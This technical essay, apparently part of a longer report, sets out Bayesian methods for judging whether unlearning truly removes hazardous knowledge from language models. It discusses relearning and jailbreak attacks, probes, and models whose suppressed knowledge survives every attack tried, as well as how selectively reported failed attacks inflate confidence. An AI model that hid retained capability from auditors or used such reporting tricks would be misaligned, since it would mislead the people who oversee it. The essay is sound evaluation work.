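A prior based only on counting past methods leaves out what is known about how they work. For example, Dang and colleagues changed only some of the weights in three layers of their models, so whatever the other layers stored is still there. That is a reason to set a low prior probability that the knowledge is gone.

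Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned something removes the knowledge itself. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs hardly differed, and gave a randomly initialized network the same training. When they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model regained Korean quickly, while the randomly initialized network learned it about as slowly as the reference model. An experiment on multiplication and division gave the same result.

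The two copies produced almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. A method that only trains a model's outputs away from the forgotten answers should therefore have a low prior of having removed the knowledge, even if those outputs look good.

Developers rarely have a reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlearned models as teachers. They applied three ordinary unlearning methods and trained a fresh network to copy each unlearned model (distillation). The fresh networks relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were about as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

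A fresh student network starts without the knowledge and can acquire it only from the teacher's outputs or the text used for distillation, so removal is plausible but not guaranteed. Distillation worked less well for arithmetic when the teacher had been trained with RMU. That teacher still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the best method. A student might also copy subtler traces, such as the abnormally low probabilities that Kaleem's suppressed models gave to the right answers.

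Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

where β sets the scale of the noise and α ranges from 0, which leaves the model as it was, to 1, which replaces it with noise. Repairing heavier damage takes more computing but makes relearning slower. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. That comparison comes from small models and simple tasks. Lee and colleagues report that the method also improves resistance on WMDP.

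Filtering the training data shows how well a model resists extraction when the knowledge is probably absent, although it isn't unlearning, because it prevents the model from learning the material at all. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the safeguards they added after training could withstand. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, but so could any capable model that had never learned it. For that attack, f is close to 1, so success is not evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

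The prior for a filtered model should depend mainly on the filter's errors. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from hazardous biology papers. A relevant document that used different words could have stayed in the training data.

There are too few tests of filtering or distillation to estimate a removal rate reliably. If an auditor counts either method as one success in one trial, the rule of succession gives a prior of 2/3, and a failed attack with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises it to 91%. But the evidence for that success is slow relearning, which is only another failed attack, so the argument for a high prior depends more on how these methods work than on the count.

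### Judging software by earlier products

Engineers face a similar problem when they assess safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), contains the closest worked-out theory. They call a program perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs, and examine how far the success of earlier programs from the same development process supports the claim that a new one is perfect. In an audit, removal corresponds to perfection, and earlier unlearned models to the earlier programs.

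Nobody knows for certain that an earlier program was perfect, only that it hasn't failed yet. Let θ be the probability that the process produces a perfect program, and R the probability that it produces an imperfect one that still passes n tests. The probability that k programs all pass is

(θ + R)ᵏ.

The record of successes depends only on the sum θ + R, so it can't show how much each contributes. In an audit, R is the probability that a method leaves the knowledge in the model but hides it from every attack tried so far. If d is the probability that at least one of those attacks would find knowledge that is still there, then R = (1 − θ)(1 − d).

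Experts struggle to state a complete prior for quantities like these. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for only a few probabilities and use the least favourable prior that fits them. In one example, an assessor gives a 5% probability that θ is below 0.9 and a 10% probability that it is below 0.99. The table shows how much of the 5% remains after every earlier program has passed all its tests.

| Failure rate of an imperfect program | Earlier programs | Tests of each | Remaining doubt |
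|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.9% |

When 10,000 tests are enough to expose almost any imperfect program, testing more programs reduces doubt far more than running more tests. But when imperfect programs fail only once in a million demands, 10,000 tests expose about 1% of them, and even 50 programs that pass every test barely reduce the doubt. Similarly, a long list of unlearning methods that survived weak prompts is weak evidence about the next method.

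Good results can even increase the doubt. In a more general version of the model, where the assessor gives one probability for θ and one for R, ten flawless programs raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the least favourable prior allows for a process that makes only reliable programs but slightly too few perfect ones, and every success makes that process more plausible. Likewise, a developer whose models keep surviving attacks may be good at either removing knowledge or hiding it.

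More prior information can prevent this. Zhao and colleagues add a second probability for θ and an upper limit on R. With ten programs, the doubt falls to 3.5% if R can't exceed 0.06, but rises to 5.2% if R could be almost 0.1. For an auditor, a good record therefore supports a high prior only if the attacks would have exposed most hidden knowledge.

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, compared a good record of previous products with tests of the new product itself. They imagined three products that had each handled 10 million demands without failing. Under their less opinionated priors, the probability that a fourth would do the same was about 0.75. Without that record, but after the fourth product had handled 10 million demands without failing, the probability that it would handle another 10 million was over 0.9. With both kinds of evidence,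 the probability was 0.98 to 0.99.

Littlewood and Wright conclude that a good record raises confidence only modestly. This understates the effect in one sense, since one of their priors started at 0.06. They argue that even a flawless record is a poor substitute for testing the product itself. Their figures also predict only that a product will keep passing tests, which an unlearned model could do while still holding the knowledge.

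### Objections to using the record

A 10% prior is reasonable even for a new method, because every method in the record was once new. Developers may object that this prior counts the failures of other methods against theirs, but strong enough evidence can overcome it. Reaching a 95% probability from a 10% prior requires a likelihood ratio of 171, nine times the 19 required from even odds.

A developer can also argue that a method belongs in a different reference class. Suppose that an auditor gives a 30% chance that a new method works in a genuinely different way, and would then give it even odds of achieving removal. Otherwise, the usual 10% applies. The prior is

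0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22,

and the required ratio drops from 171 to about 67. The case for a different class should come from evidence about the mechanism, such as which weights the method changes, and not from the name of the method. DUET and Lee and colleagues' method both use distillation, but DUET distils refusals into a model's weights, while Lee and colleagues' gains come from replacing or damaging the old weights.

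The record may also be a biased sample. Zhao and colleagues warn that earlier products must come from a similar process and that assessors may pick them in a way that correlates with quality. Researchers who attack unlearning may be more likely to publish when they succeed. If they published every break but only half of their failures to break methods that had achieved removal, eight published breaks and no removals would justify a prior probability of removal of about 15% instead of 10%. The facts removed in earlier tests should also resemble the facts being assessed. Deeb and Roger's attack recovered facts from pretraining much more reliably than invented birthdays, so success at removing planted facts is weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous biology.

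Double counting is a more serious danger. Suppose a developer reports that fine-tuning failed to recover anything from a model, a result with a likelihood ratio of 5. An auditor uses it to raise the prior from 10% to 36%, then lists the same experiment among the failed attempts and multiplies the odds by 5 again. This gives 74%, although the experiment justifies only 36%. Littlewood and Wright's model avoids this by keeping the records of other products separate from tests of the product under assessment, so that each result is counted once. An auditor can do the same by setting the prior from other models and using every attack on the audited model only in the likelihood ratio.

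A subtler problem arises when the same study supplies both the prior and d. Using one study for both is legitimate, because the removal rate and the detection probability are different quantities, but both estimates depend on what the auditor assumes about any method that resisted the attack. Suppose again that an attack broke seven of eight methods, and that d has not been measured elsewhere. If the eighth model still holds the knowledge, the prior for a new method is 1/10, d is 8/10, and a failed attack on the new model gives a 36% probability of absence. If the eighth model has lost the knowledge, the prior is 2/10, d is 8/9, and the probability of absence is 69%.

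The auditor shouldn't take the prior from one case and d from the other. With uniform priors on both quantities, the odds are 9 to 8 that the eighth model has lost the knowledge, and a calculation that allows for both cases gives 54%. Measuring d on separate models, such as those with planted knowledge, makes the answer depend less on the unresolved eighth model.

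## Repeating the same attack

Many attacks are cheap to repeat, so an audit may report that the same one failed twenty times. If the attempts are independent, and each finds knowledge that is present with probability d, then all n of them miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. With f = 0, they all fail whenever the knowledge is absent, so the likelihood ratio is

1/(1 − d)ⁿ.

At d = 0.2, one failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, but twenty have a combined ratio of 87, which raises a 10% probability of absence to 91%.

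The formula is right if the auditor knows d exactly and each attempt has an independent chance of success. But a model that always picks its most probable next word will give the same answer if asked the same question twenty times, so the twenty attempts count as one. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that even with sampling on, unlearned models leaked hardly more in many replies than in one if the software drew only from the few most likely words. Fine-tuning involves more randomness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data with the same settings got different harmfulness scores when only the random seed changed. Rerunning a fine-tuning attack with a new seed therefore counts as a new attempt, though all the runs may still fail for the same reason.

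### When d is uncertain

Suppose the auditor has no idea how good the attack is and gives d a uniform prior. The probability that n attempts all miss knowledge that is present is then the average of (1 − d)ⁿ over all values of d:

∫₀¹ (1 − d)ⁿ dd = 1/(n + 1).

With f = 0, the likelihood ratio is n + 1. Twenty failures give a ratio of 21, which raises a 10% probability of absence to 70%.

The rule of succession gives the same answer one attempt at a time. If the knowledge is present, the first attempt fails with probability 1/2, the second with probability 2/3, the third with probability 3/4, and so on. The product of the first n terms is 1/(n + 1). Each failure suggests that the attack may be weak, which makes the next failure less surprising. The first failure doubles the odds that the knowledge is absent, while the twentieth multiplies them by only 21/20.

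Measuring d helps, but a small sample leaves it uncertain. Suppose an attack succeeded in 2 of 10 trials on known-positive models. The rule of succession puts d at 3/12, and using 0.25 in the simple formula gives a ratio of 315 for twenty failures. But the chance of failure rises with each failed attempt, from 9/12 for the first to 10/13 for the second and eventually 28/31 for the twentieth. The product of all twenty is 1/27, so the ratio is 27. An auditor who used 0.25 would report a 97% probability of absence instead of 75%.

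Language models show the same pattern over repeated attempts at a task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated jailbreaks with 159 harmful prompts. For any one problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The average chance across problems or prompts usually fell much more slowly, because a few very hard cases came to dominate it. They also prove that if the density of d near zero is proportional to d^(b − 1), the average chance of n failures shrinks in proportion to n^(−b) when n is large. A uniform prior is the case b = 1. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law.

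With f = 0, the likelihood ratio then grows as n^b. If b were 0.3, doubling the ratio would take about ten times as many attempts. The ratio grows faster when there are no very hard cases. For one Llama model, every prompt eventually produced a jailbreak, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on unlearned models. They sampled 200 replies to each question about TOFU's invented authors and estimated how often at least one of 128 replies would contain the answer. The last column below compares each model with one retrained without the facts, on the assumption that the unlearned models still hold them.

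| Model | Leaks in 1 reply | Leaks in 128 replies | Likelihood ratio of 128 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% | 3.3 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 1.5 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | 0.84 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.39 |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% | – |

If every answer had a 28.8% chance of leaking in each reply, the original model would get through 128 replies without leaking the answer for about one question in 10¹⁹. It actually did so for 11.4% of the questions, although nobody had tried to make it forget anything. The retrained model eventually gave the right answer to 62% of the questions, presumably by guessing or because the scoring was lenient, so f is far from zero.

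Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples a model's replies during unlearning and trains the model against those that leak, so it targets this attack. If RULE does not remove facts from a model, 128 failures lower the probability that the facts are absent from 10% to 4%, because a model that never learned them would probably have guessed right at least once.

### The ceiling set by blind attacks

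An attack may also have no chance of success, however often the auditor repeats it. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO produced gibberish, so its leak score stayed at zero no matter how many replies they sampled. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes how unlearning can make a model fail every multiple-choice question just by disturbing the ranking of a few answer letters, while a decoder trained on the model's internal states can still write out the answers. An auditor who repeated the multiple-choice test on such a model would learn nothing more about whether it retains those answers.

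Let β be the probability that the attack is blind if the knowledge is present. A blind attack always fails, and a working one fails n times with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. With f = 0, the likelihood ratio is

1 / [β + (1 − β)(1 − d)ⁿ].

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the ratio approaches 1/β. With d = 0.2 and a 30% chance that the attack is blind (β = 0.3), twenty failures give a ratio of 3.2, and more failures can't raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Repeating this attack can therefore raise a 10% prior probability that the model lacks the knowledge to at most 27%.

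| Failures | d is exactly 0.2 | d has a uniform prior | d is 0.2, with a 30% chance that the attack is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 87 | 21 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 101 | 3.3 |

The uniform prior gives the largest ratios at first because its average d is 0.5. By the twentieth failure, the possibility that d is close to zero matters more than the average.

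Searchers faced this problem after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later estimated where the wreck lay, given all the failed searches. For the early search for floating debris, they used a formula like the one above. They thought there was a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons, so they set the probability of a miss to 0.7 + 0.3q, where q is the probability that a working search would miss. Even if q were zero, the failed search could lower the odds of a location by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

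They treated the beacons differently. Allowing for crash damage, they estimated a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon on a pass within range, and multiplied a location's probability of a miss by 0.23 for each such pass. Two passes would reduce it to 5%. But a dead beacon is silent on every pass, and their estimates imply about a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, so the probability of a miss should never have fallen below that.

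The search analysts doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The next search found the wreck within a week, in an area that the second map marked as likely and that ships had already covered while listening for the beacons. One recovered beacon gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, repeats the paper's conclusion that calculating beacon failure and location jointly would have been better than drawing two separate maps. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because somebody had already searched it.

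### When more failures weaken the case

If f is above zero, a long run of failures can become less convincing as it grows. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, explain why with a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick the culprit from a line of people. They assume, based on an earlier experiment, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt.

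Starting from even odds, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79%, two raise it to 91% and three to 94%. Further unanimous identifications lower it, to 92% with four witnesses and 59% with ten. Ten honest witnesses would hardly ever all agree, even about a guilty suspect, so their agreement is mainly evidence of a biased identity parade. Gunn and colleagues see similar reasoning in the Talmud, under which a court had to acquit a defendant it unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

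The same can happen in an audit. Suppose that an attack has d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, and that there is a 5% chance that the test setup is broken, so that every attempt fails whether or not the model has the knowledge. After n failures, the ratio is

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ).

The table starts from a 10% probability of absence.

| Failures | Ratio if the setup certainly works | Ratio with a 5% chance that it is broken | Probability of absence | Probability that the setup is broken |
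|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 33% | 22% |
| 7 | 61 | 8.8 | 49% | 49% |
| 20 | 127,000 | 3.3 | 27% | 81% |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 | 11% | 99% |

The last three columns allow for a broken setup. The evidence for absence peaks at seven failures and almost disappears by fifty. An attack on a model without the knowledge should still appear to succeed about one time in ten, so fifty attempts should produce about five false recoveries. If there are none, the setup is probably broken, and a broken setup gives no information about the model.

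An apparent success can therefore strengthen the case for absence. If a broken setup never reports a success, one success in twenty attempts proves that the setup works. The result is then about 14,000 times as likely under f = 0.1 as under d = 0.5. That figure depends on knowing d exactly. With a uniform prior on d, the ratio is 5.7 for one success in twenty and 1.7 for none, so the single success is still stronger evidence of absence than no successes.

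There is no such fall when f = 0. Every attempt on a model without the knowledge then fails whether the setup works or not, so the top of the fraction is always 1:

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ).

The denominator shrinks with every failure, so the ratio rises towards its limit of 1/0.05, or 20. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers always passes a prime and passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should let a composite through no more than once in 2¹²⁸ trials. But they estimate a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a memory error has altered the program so that it passes everything. After about 21 rounds, this risk is larger than the risk of an unlucky pass, and further rounds add little. Passing these extra rounds still doesn't make a number less likely to be prime, because a prime would also have passed them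 all.

The ratio in the example falls only if the fault that blinds the attack also prevents false recoveries, as a scoring bug that marks every answer wrong would. An attack that is blind only because it can't reach the hidden knowledge can still produce false recoveries at the usual rate. A long run without any is then equally unlikely whether the attack is blind or the model lacks the knowledge, so it doesn't favour blindness, and the ratio would again rise towards 20.

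### Doubt about independence

An auditor may doubt that the attempts are independent without having a particular fault in mind. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, build this doubt into the assessment of safety-critical software. In their setting, a passed test corresponds to a failed attack.

In their model, x is the probability that the software fails on a given demand, and λ is the probability that it fails on a demand if it failed on the previous one. If λ = x, the tests are independent, and the software passes all n of them with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger than x, passes and failures come in clusters. If λ = 1, every result matches the first, so the software passes all n tests with probability 1 − x, however large n is.

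Salako and Zhao apply the model to a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the safety protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Three imaginary assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets this target. Each allows a 5% chance that results cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs after a run of passes.

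At first, doubt about independence makes little difference. As the passes accumulate, an assessor who assumes independence becomes almost certain that the system meets the target. The confidence of an assessor who doubts independence grows more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. The fall is due to the possibility that test results cluster, while the possibility that they alternate has no noticeable effect. If the results were perfectly clustered, software that fails slightly more often than the target allows would still pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

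The fall to zero is a worst case that depends on the prior. These assessors give no probability to software that never fails. Any software with independent tests would therefore fail eventually, and after enough passes only the clustered explanation is left. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which doubt about independence matters much less if the prior allows for faultless software. An audit with f = 0 resembles this second case because a model without the knowledge never produces a success. Absence therefore remains a possible explanation for any number of failures, and doubt about independence limits confidence in absence but doesn't drive it to zero.

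Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, allow for faultless software and find that a run of passes supports predicting more passes even under the least favourable assumptions. For example, if a car's control system had a 50% chance of being faultless and a fleet has used it for a year without failure, the chance of another year without failure is above 80%. Similarly, twenty failures of an attack are better evidence that the same attack will fail again than that the knowledge is gone.

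They also warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. An assessor may seem harsh for assuming that any faulty program will fail often, but this assumption makes the assessor almost certain that a program is faultless after it passes a few tests. The equivalent in an audit is to assume that hidden knowledge is easy to extract. A cautious auditor should assume a low d, and can rule out values near zero only by showing that the attack works.

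### Check the attack before repeating it

After a few failures, the auditor should run the same attack on a known-positive model before repeating it on the audited one. In the example with a 5% chance of a broken setup, seven failures have a ratio of 8.8 and put the probability of absence at 49%. Thirteen more would reduce it to 27%. But if the attack succeeds on the known-positive model, the setup is not broken, the ratio for the original seven failures becomes 61, and the probability of absence rises to 87%.

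The attack works only half the time in this example, so the auditor may need several tries on the known-positive model. If the first five fail, the probability that the setup is broken rises from 49% to 97%, and the auditor should look for the fault. The check has to use the same software and settings as the audit. A check that ran one prompt at a time would have missed the word-alignment bug in Kaleem's software.

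A successful check rules out only the faults that would have made it fail. Suppose that the 30% chance of a blind attack consists of a 20% chance of a bug and a 10% chance that the attack can't reach knowledge hidden in the suspected way. If the attack succeeds on a known-positive model in which nobody has hidden the knowledge, that rules out a bug. The chance that the attack is blind falls to 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, and the ceiling on the ratio rises from 3.3 to 8. Twenty failures then have a ratio of 7.4 and raise a 10% probability of absence to 45%, compared with 27% before the check. To raise the ceiling further, the auditor needs a known-positive model that hides the knowledge in the suspected way, or a different attack that doesn't share the weakness.

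### Stopping early and leaving out results

An auditor may plan fifty attempts and stop after seven because the answer seems clear or the money has run out. This doesn't bias the likelihood ratio, provided that the report includes every attempt. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof. Let x be the results so far, and suppose that the decision to stop depends only on x. Then

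P(stop | x, absent) = P(stop | x, present) = 1,

so the decision multiplies the top and bottom of the likelihood ratio by the same number and cancels out. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, contrast this with the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance. A researcher who checks the p-value repeatedly and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will find a false effect more than 5% of the time.

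A developer could keep testing in the hope of reaching a high ratio, but the chance of ever reaching a ratio of k in favour of the wrong hypothesis is at most 1/k. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) attributes this bound to the statistician Herbert Robbins. With d = 0.2 and f = 0, a ratio of 20 takes fourteen failures in a row, which a model that still has the knowledge produces only 4.4% of the time. The bound holds only if the values of d and f are right. Hendriksen and colleagues similarly warn about priors that people adopt for convenience and don't fully believe.

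Stopping causes bias if the decision to stop depends on something the report leaves out. Suppose a developer sees the recovery scores rising towards the threshold, stops, and reports only that every attempt failed. That decision is more likely if the knowledge is present, so its probability does not cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

Leaving out successes is worse. Suppose a developer repeats an attack until it has failed twenty times and reports only the failures. With d = 0.2, this takes about 25 attempts on a model that has the knowledge and, if f = 0, exactly twenty on one that doesn't. Either way, the report will list twenty failures, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who mistook the report for a complete record would use a likelihood ratio of 87 and put the probability of absence at 91% instead of 10%.

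Milder selection does less damage. Suppose the developer runs five batches of twenty attempts and publishes one in which every attempt failed. If the knowledge is present, the chance that at least one batch fails completely is

1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.056,

so the ratio is about 18 and the probability of absence is 66%. To calculate this, the reader has to know that there were five batches. If the developer had published all five, a single success in any of them would have proved that the model still had the knowledge.

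## Combining different kinds of attack

An auditor who has reached the limit of one attack can try a different kind, such as fine-tuning after prompt searches have failed. The auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of the two failures only if the attacks fail independently within each hypothesis. Among models that have the knowledge, the failure of one attack must not change the chance that the other fails, and the same must hold among models that lack it. Across all models, the results will still be related, because both depend on whether the model has the knowledge.

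If the attacks have detection probabilities d₁ and d₂, the probability that both fail when the knowledge is present is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + c,

where c is the covariance of the two results among models with the knowledge. It is zero if the attacks are independent and positive if they tend to miss the same models. False recoveries have a covariance of their own, c₀, so the likelihood ratio for two failures is

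[(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + c₀] / [(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + c].

Suppose that two attacks each succeed on 80% of the models that have the knowledge (d = 0.8) and never give a false positive (f = 0). If their failures on these models are independent, two failures give a likelihood ratio of 1/0.04, or 25, in favor of the model lacking the knowledge. If the covariance c between the failures is 0.06, a correlation of 0.375, the ratio drops to 10. At the maximum, c = 0.16, the attacks miss the same models and the ratio is 5, the same as for one attack alone.

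Vets have the same problem when they give an animal two blood tests. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, calculate such covariances for infections in pigs and cattle. When two tests tend to miss the same infected animals, using both detects fewer infections than independence would predict. This is easy to overlook because standard tools assume independence. Ausvet states this assumption on the page for its online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*.

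The covariance often comes from a hidden difference between the cases. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) examines a hidden factor that splits patients into two groups and changes the sensitivity of both tests. If a share w of the models with the knowledge hide it in one way and the rest in another, and the attacks' detection probabilities differ between the two groups by Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

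c = w(1 − w)Δ₁Δ₂.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and each attack has d = 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Each attack's average d is 0.5, so two failures would have a ratio of 4 if the attacks were independent. If both attacks are strong against the same group, c is 0.16 and the ratio is only 2.4. If they are strong against different groups, c is −0.16 and the ratio is 11. Two failures are therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge when the attacks are strong against different groups than when they are independent.

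*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* also finds that ignoring dependence usually causes little bias. That result concerns estimates from a whole set of patients, so it offers little reassurance to an auditor whose attacks have all failed. If d = 0.95 for both attacks and they are independent, the chance that both miss knowledge the model has is 0.0025. A covariance of only 0.01 raises that chance to 0.0125 and cuts the likelihood ratio from 400 to 80.

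The simplest way to allow for dependence is to run both attacks on the same known-positive models and count how often both miss. If both miss 3 of 50, the rule of succession puts the joint miss rate at 4/52, and a double failure has a ratio of 13 when f = 0. The auditor doesn't need d₁, d₂ or c. Without known-positive models, the task is much harder. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that classical methods need at least four tests to estimate dependence when none is a gold standard. Three tests give eight patterns of results, and therefore seven independent proportions, but even a statistical model that assumes no dependence has seven parameters to estimate.

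### Evidence that attacks fail together

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to examine how the gains from their eleven attacks varied across 65 unlearned models. This method finds a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation. They gave more weight to models that had unlearned well without losing general ability. Three components explained 89% of the variation, compared with the roughly 27% expected if the eleven attacks varied equally and independently.

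The five prompt attacks were the most alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The six tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with each other and with the prompt attacks. Attacks that worked in similar ways mostly clustered together, with some exceptions. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text both change the weights, yet their results resembled those of prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Two ways of fine-tuning on biology papers, one changing all the weights and the other only a small add-on, differed from each other more than prompt attacks did from attacks on activations. An auditor therefore can't assume that two attacks are independent just because one changes the prompt and the other changes the weights.

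When correlations are this high, running many prompt attacks adds little evidence beyond running one. Suppose five attacks each have d = 0.3 and f = 0. If they were independent, five failures would have a ratio of 5.9 and would raise a 10% probability of absence to 40%. If their successes have a correlation of 0.8, and a beta distribution describes how d varies between models, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises to only 15%, compared with 14% after a single failure.

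These correlations are only a rough guide to c. They describe gains in accuracy rather than successes and failures at a fixed threshold, and they come from 65 closely related models. Che and colleagues also did not put all eleven attacks on the same scale, so attacks with large gains dominate the analysis. The 89% therefore doesn't mean that eleven failures are worth exactly three independent ones.

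Prompt attacks can also give very different results. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), a gradient-guided prompt search raised the biology accuracy of one unlearned Llama model from 27% to 62%, while accuracy was only 25% under two attacks that needed no access to the model's internals. On a Zephyr model unlearned by a different method, one of those two attacks, which was spread over several turns of conversation, reached 54%, compared with 49% for the search. The strongest attack depends on the model, so a correlation measured on one set of models may not hold for another.

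Probes and relearning are related too. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe called J-Access on 398 unlearned models. The test gave each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming the author, translated the model's intermediate states into words, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest words. It counted only questions on which the model didn't say the name. The score is 1 if the name is as accessible as in the original model and 0 if it is only as accessible as in a reference model.

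They then fine-tuned a selection of these models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70). The score correlated more weakly, at 0.35, with how many answers came back beyond what the same training achieved on the reference model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also finds strong correlations between its own measure of knowledge left in a model's internal states and the success of two attacks, one of them fine-tuning. A clean probe result therefore partly predicts that fine-tuning will fail, so counting both failures at full weight counts some of the same evidence twice.

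### Averaging over ways of hiding

An auditor can model this dependence by listing the ways in which the knowledge might be hidden and estimating each attack's d for each of them. Within one way of hiding, it is more reasonable to treat the attacks as independent. If way j has probability wⱼ and attack i has detection probability dᵢⱼ against it, the probability that every attack fails when the knowledge is present is

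Σⱼ wⱼ Πᵢ (1 − dᵢⱼ).

The auditor multiplies the chances of failure within each way first, and only then averages over the ways.

This invented example sets f = 0 for every attack. If the knowledge is present, there is a 60% chance that the model merely suppresses its answers, a 30% chance that unlearning has scrambled its internal representations, and a 10% chance that the knowledge is hidden in a way nobody has thought of.

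| Way of hiding | Probability | d, paraphrased prompts | d, fine-tuning | d, probe | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output suppression | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Scrambled representations | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.855 |

The overall chance that all three fail is

0.6 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.855 = 0.116,

so the likelihood ratio is 8.6. An auditor who averaged each attack's d first would get 0.375, 0.82 and 0.635, and multiplying the three separate ratios would give 24. From a 10% prior, the correct posterior is 49%, and the incorrect one is 73%.

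The three failures also change which way of hiding is most likely if the knowledge is still there. In that case, the probability of output suppression falls from 60% to 2%, because fine-tuning would almost certainly have exposed it. The probability of scrambled representations falls from 30% to 24%, while the probability of an unknown way of hiding rises from 10% to 73%. Even perfect attacks on the two known ways would raise the probability that the knowledge is absent to only 57%.

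Nobody can measure the probability of an unknown way of hiding, and the result depends heavily on it. If that probability were 1% instead of 10%, with the other two ways keeping their relative proportions, the likelihood ratio would be 24 and the posterior 72%. At 30%, the ratio would be 3.6 and the posterior 28%. An auditor should report the result for several values of this probability.

Knowledge of the unlearning method can help set the other probabilities. Yang and Yeung found that methods which train a model to make the target text less likely mostly suppress the wordings used in that training. Their test with new wordings rejected 77% to 87% of the models from these methods. Some other models, made by switching off or subtracting weights, lost the facts across wordings, but this also damaged their recall of facts they should have kept. Paraphrased prompts should therefore have a high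 d for the first kind of method and a low d for the second.

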